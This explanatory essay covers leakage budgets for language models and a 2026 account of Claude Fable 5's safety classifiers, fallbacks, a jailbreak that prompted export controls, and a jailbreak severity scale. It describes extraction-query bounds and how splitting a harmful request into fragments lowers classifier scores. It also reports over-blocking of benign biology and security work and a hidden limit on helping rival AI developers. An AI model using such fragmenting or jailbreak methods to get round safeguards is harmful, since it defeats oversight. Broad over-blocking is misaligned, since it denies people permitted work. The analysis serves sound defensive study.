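Some recent work applies similar budgets to language models, mainly where there is a definite secret to protect. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a ledger for an assistant that answers questions with the help of a private document. At each step, the program compares the probabilities for the next word with a reference. It lets the document influence the word only as far as the remaining budget allows, then deducts the amount used. The budgets of separate answers add up, so the owner should keep one ledger for each document.

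A limit on average information can still permit large leaks. A random six-digit code contains about 20 bits. With a budget of 5.8 bits per answer, a reader's chance of guessing the code could be as high as 34%. A system can stay within that budget by revealing the entire code about a third of the time and nothing otherwise.

A ledger also has to account for repetition. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) describes an experiment in which 60 firms each asked a language model 16 questions about the same prices and costs, which they had disguised before sending. An observer who linked the questions recovered more of the figures as the questions accumulated if the firm used a new disguise every time, but recovery stayed near the level for a single question if the firm kept one disguise. A clinic that adds fresh noise to the same count every day has a similar problem, because a reader can average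 the noise away.

A running total of leaked information misses some of an attacker's preparation. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) models an attacker who infers a yes-or-no fact about a private text from harmless outputs. The attacker can study the same public model to learn how it leaks before choosing a victim.

Measuring leakage is also useful for estimating what an attack costs. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive a minimum number of queries. If the secret is one of *K* equally likely options, each reply leaks *I* bits on average, and the attacker accepts a chance of failure *f*, the attacker needs at least

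((1 − *f*) × log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*

queries. For a secret with about a million options and a 10% chance of failure, this gives 17 queries at one bit per reply and 170 at a tenth of a bit. Halving the leakage doubles the minimum, so a service can make an attack more expensive without making it impossible.

In tests on seven models, attacks that adapted to the replies followed this pattern. They needed about a thousand queries when the service showed only its answers, about a hundred when it also showed word probabilities, and a few dozen when it showed the model's reasoning. A defender should treat these figures cautiously, because Kaneko and Baldwin used estimates that can understate the leakage, in which case an attacker may need fewer queries.

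### Where knowledge differs from a database

A database consists of records, so the clinic can compare its answers with those it would have given without Maria's record, but dangerous knowledge doesn't divide into units like this. The spice has 16 options because the example was set up that way, and *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* tested its measure on multiple-choice questions, which come with a list of answers. Nobody has a list of every answer to an open question about how to build a weapon, and many of those answers would be partly right. A ledger for such knowledge would also need a reference for comparison, presumably a model identical to the original except that it lacked the forbidden knowledge. But removing everything that helps with a chemical weapon would also remove much of ordinary chemistry.

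Leakage also depends on what the attacker already knows. The same answer about allergies leaks 0.125 bits to one thief and a full bit to another, and the bakery can't tell them apart. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) describes a measure that compares what an attacker can expect to gain before and after seeing an output, and takes the worst case over all the attacker's possible aims. The operator then doesn't need to know what the attacker wants, but still needs probabilities for the secret's possible values.

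Those probabilities can mislead if they come from the attacker's own beliefs. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) points out that the traditional definition uses the attacker's beliefs both to predict what the attacker will guess and to judge whether the guess is likely to be right. Because an attacker can be confident and wrong, it recommends separating these two uses.

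Finally, an operator has to decide whose budget an answer should count against. If every user has a separate budget, users can pool their answers without the operator noticing. Sun and colleagues' proof that requests alone cannot reveal such pooling also covers anything the service computes from those requests, including draft answers and the model's activations. A single shared budget would prevent users from getting around the limit this way, as it does for a database, but it would also count honest users' questions against one another. A bakery with a shared budget would have to turn away the fourth customer with a new list of allergies, even if the first three were strangers who only wanted to know whether they could eat the cake.

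## Claude Fable 5: blocking a wide margin around the forbidden category

An operator who can't measure how much an answer gives away can block far more than the clearly harmful requests. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which in June 2026 was the most capable model it had offered to the public. Its classifiers, like those described earlier, were trained from a written constitution. They intercepted nearly all questions about biology and many about computer security, although Anthropic knew that a great many of these questions were harmless.

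### A weaker model as the fallback

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. Everyone else got Fable 5, with the safeguards on. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this a fallback and said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved one. The rate varies widely between users, since a novelist might never see a fallback while a biologist would get one for most work questions.

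The announced classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable 5's answers). *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also placed a hidden limit on Fable 5's help for researchers building competing AI models, and dropped the policy within days. Users can't contest or work around a block they don't know about. Anthropic's help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, now lists a narrow set of AI development tasks among the requests that visibly fall back to another model.

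Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and the models could now do more of the practical work. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and did better than programs built specifically for proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a request for that help need not mention a weapon.

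A fallback costs an honest user less than a refusal, so it also changes how much an operator can afford to block. Let *q* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the extra harm if the strong model answers a harmful one, and *C* the cost to an honest user who doesn't get the strong model's answer. Blocking is worthwhile when

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *C*, or equivalently *q* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

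Suppose that a missed harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as a refusal to an honest user. The operator should block any request with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. If a decent answer from the weaker model removes four-fifths of the honest user's loss, the cut-off drops to about 1 in 5,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones, but a wider margin is justified when blocking an honest user does less harm.

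### The diagram in words

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the margin with a diagram that places all cybersecurity requests on a line, from clearly benign on the left to clearly harmful on the right. Between them are ambiguous requests, which could serve defence or attack. The classifier blocks everything to the right of a boundary, which Anthropic sets to the left of the ambiguous requests. The strip between the boundary and the ambiguous requests is the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

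The same line is used to sort jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier, but the request lies inside the safety margin, or sometimes among the ambiguous ones, so the answer is unlikely to do harm. With a wide margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary has still not reached anything dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of them.

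Anthropic makes this argument about jailbreaks, but it applies to fragments too. When a harmful request is split, each piece scores lower than the whole because it looks more innocent. Suppose that a request for a bakery's entire secret recipe scores 0.95, and that its five steps, requested separately, score 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05. A filter that blocks at 0.80 stops the full request but allows every step. One that blocks at 0.25 stops three of the steps, so a thief who needs all five can't get the complete recipe.

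The operator only needs to block one necessary piece. If each of the five has a 30% chance of falling inside the margin, independently of the others, a thief gets them all with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Real attackers do better because they choose where to split the request and can reword a piece that is blocked. Any margin wide enough to include the step that scores 0.05 would also block ordinary cooks.

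The thief still gets answers to the blocked steps from the weaker model. If those answers are good enough, the margin has achieved nothing, but Fable 5 would have added little danger by answering instead. A fallback therefore works rather like a contribution rule, because it withholds only the help that the weaker model can't supply.

Anthropic's pre-launch tests provide more evidence about whole requests than about fragments. An outside partner found that Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful single-turn requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Testers in a bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one during brief initial testing. For attacks spread across many requests, Anthropic relies partly on stored traffic, and it began requiring that traffic be retained for 30 days, even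 for business customers.

### Four categories of cybersecurity request

In July Anthropic published a more detailed account of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block. It has four categories:

| Category | A general example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, in which someone tries to break into a system to check its defences | block until Anthropic can limit access to trustworthy users |
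| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other tools can already find | allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | debugging | allow |

Anthropic thinks prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders, though some are still part of a defender's job. High-risk dual uses are everyday work for security professionals. Anthropic says only context separates legitimate from harmful cases of dual use, meaning who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier usually can't determine the person's identity or permission from the text.

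Searching for a software vulnerability counts as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't find it, and as low-risk if they could. The category therefore depends on other companies' products. It is also awkward to apply, because a person who asks for a review of a program doesn't know what vulnerabilities it has or how hard they are to find.

### The export controls

The US government stopped Fable 5 three days after it became public. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards so that it identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit them.

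Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what followed, mostly from unnamed sources. Amazon called officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. A letter imposing export controls arrived at about 5.30, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10.

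The order barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and some of Anthropic's staff, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

An Amazon spokesman told the Washington Examiner that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). Amazon did not confirm that it had tested Fable 5.

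The government's reasons come mainly from anonymous officials. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the controls would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* also reports the argument that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

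### Was the behaviour inside the category?

Anthropic replied that the Amazon researchers had reached only a borderline case. It said the classifiers were supposed to block the request, but only as part of the safety margin, and that the model's answers were routine defensive work. To support this, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration.

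Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and agreed. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used known vulnerabilities and ones they had planted, and that the report described no new flaws in real code. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that removing the behaviour would make the model worse at defence. Dozens of security practitioners signed an open letter making a similar case. They accepted that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but said other leading models were too.

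Moussouris had dealt with an overly broad category before. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use technology, added "intrusion software" to their list. The wording also covered people who report vulnerabilities or respond to break-ins, and she spent years helping to negotiate exemptions for them.

Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had given an attacker, which on the published evidence was very little. Officials seem to have treated it as a sign that the barrier in front of a much more dangerous model could fail. That worry is reasonable, because matching the outputs in one report doesn't prove that the same technique could never extract something worse. Known and planted flaws are also a poor test of what sets a stronger model apart, since weaker models can find many of them. But the margin exists so that a bypass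 can get past some of the blocking without reaching the forbidden category, and Anthropic had said at launch that preventing every jailbreak was probably impossible. If any bypass justified withdrawal, no company could keep a model this strong on sale.

Senator Mark Warner, who thinks some export restrictions on AI may be warranted, objected to the process. He told CyberScoop that such decisions need clear rules and consistent standards, and questioned whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had played a part.

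### The return, and a price for it

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

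The behaviour could be blocked after all, but Moussouris was right about the drawback. Anthropic said that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which its own list classes as benign. The company had therefore widened the margin that was in dispute. In a 2 July post, "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders", Moussouris added that the shutdown had inconvenienced Chinese developers without slowing them down.

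### Severity depends on what else is available

Nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from adding up scores for four things:

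- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. In other cases, assessors can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. The breadth score is somewhat relevant to split tasks, because a technique that works on many steps is more likely to cover all the steps an attack needs.

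Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to discover the flaw, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Doing the same today would give no gain, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. Anthropic explains that the level changes "because the baseline moved," even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

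According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, so the finding would presumably also be CJS-0. An official who accepted the scale could still have disputed the score, but the dispute would have been about something testable.

Under this approach, no list of the requests in the category can be permanent. A request to find a certain kind of flaw may be high-risk in June and low-risk in December, even though neither the request nor the model has changed, because someone has released another model that can do it. Moussouris expected many systems, including foreign ones with freely downloadable weights, to match Fable 5 within months. Each such release moves requests out of the category for every company, so a company with weak safeguards can lower the standard for all the others.

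New tools can also move the line the other way by making a model's answer more useful to an attacker, as Jones and colleagues showed by pairing models. Scoring a jailbreak of Fable 5 only by whether another model could have given the same answer would miss this effect.

Anthropic doesn't apply the baseline to everything. It blocks ransomware outright, even though other tools can write it, and it blocks automatic exploit generation even when the flaw is already public.

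### Biology questions in August

The margin was widest for biology users, who probably had the most to complain about. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a new classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. People could ask Fable 5 about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

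Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research. If it does, roughly 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks in those tests prevented no harm. In its defence, Anthropic says that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, and that Fable 5 could significantly help someone make biological weapons.

The remaining margin is hard to narrow because useful and dangerous work overlap. Anthropic points out that producing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

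Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task. After the update, one observer joked that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Security workers had made similar jokes on launch day, when they couldn't get help with basic defensive tasks.

Some of the drawbacks come from the measures that make splitting harder. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of the user, which makes it easier to catch a harmful request scattered through several documents. But a harmless question can also trigger a fallback because of a document the user didn't write. The weaker model then stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, and if they do, the original text may trigger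 the classifier again.

To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, including those stopped by the biology classifier. An attacker who tries thousands of variations of a request has to pay for them, but so does an honest user whose question is blocked by mistake. Anthropic says it chose to charge in the areas with the lowest false positive rates.

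### Later models

Anthropic moved the boundary again with Fable 5.1, around the start of September. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says users may now search for vulnerabilities with the model, but not develop exploits for them. Partly for this reason, users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards.

Anthropic nevertheless describes the safety margin in Fable 5.1 as wider, because the model is better at cyberattacks. The margin can widen while false positives fall if the forbidden category has shrunk. Anthropic counts a false positive only when a classifier blocks something it isn't meant to block, so the company can change its error rate by changing what it forbids. An outsider who sees the rate fall needs to know how the category was defined before and after.

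How a request is treated also depends on which model receives it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 has no biology fallback because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects. The newer Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5 and has biology classifiers like Fable 5's.

| Model | Finding flaws in source code | Everyday biology | Dual-use biology research |
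|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | partly blocked | mostly to Opus 4.8 | to Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5, after the August update | partly blocked | mostly answered | mostly to Opus 5 |
| Fable 5.1 | answered | mostly answered | to Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | answered | answered | no fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | answered | answered | to Opus 5 |

All of these models hand requests for exploits to Opus 4.8. A company that releases a stronger model every few months therefore has to keep revising which requests it blocks, and a question that one model answers may be off limits to its successor. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, keeps strong safeguards in both fields, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

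### Verified access

A virologist and a poisoner may ask the same question, so a better classifier can narrow the margin only so far. The alternative is to check who is asking, as DNA companies do. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved professionals use a Mythos model with looser rules for biology, while the other safeguards stay on. By late August, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and everyone else in biology and chemistry was still limited to Opus models. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2, and security teams could apply through a separate Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model.

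OpenAI has taken the same approach. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was offering GPT-Rosalind, a model for biologists, only to selected business customers. A second programme gives vetted organisations access to OpenAI's mainline models for biology. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research must fit their institution's mission. They may use the models only for the purposes in their application. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

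Verification makes fragments easier to judge, because the company no longer has to guess a stranger's purpose from each one. It does little against a dishonest employee or someone who has stolen an approved account. OpenAI therefore asks customers to name a person responsible for insider threats and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

These programmes are also built around organisations, so an independent researcher or a student may find it hard to qualify. Location can matter too, since Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. The order of 12 June restricted access according to who was asking, and it shut out everybody because Anthropic couldn't check who they were. Verification also takes time, and a laboratory waiting for approval gets its virology answers from a weaker model.
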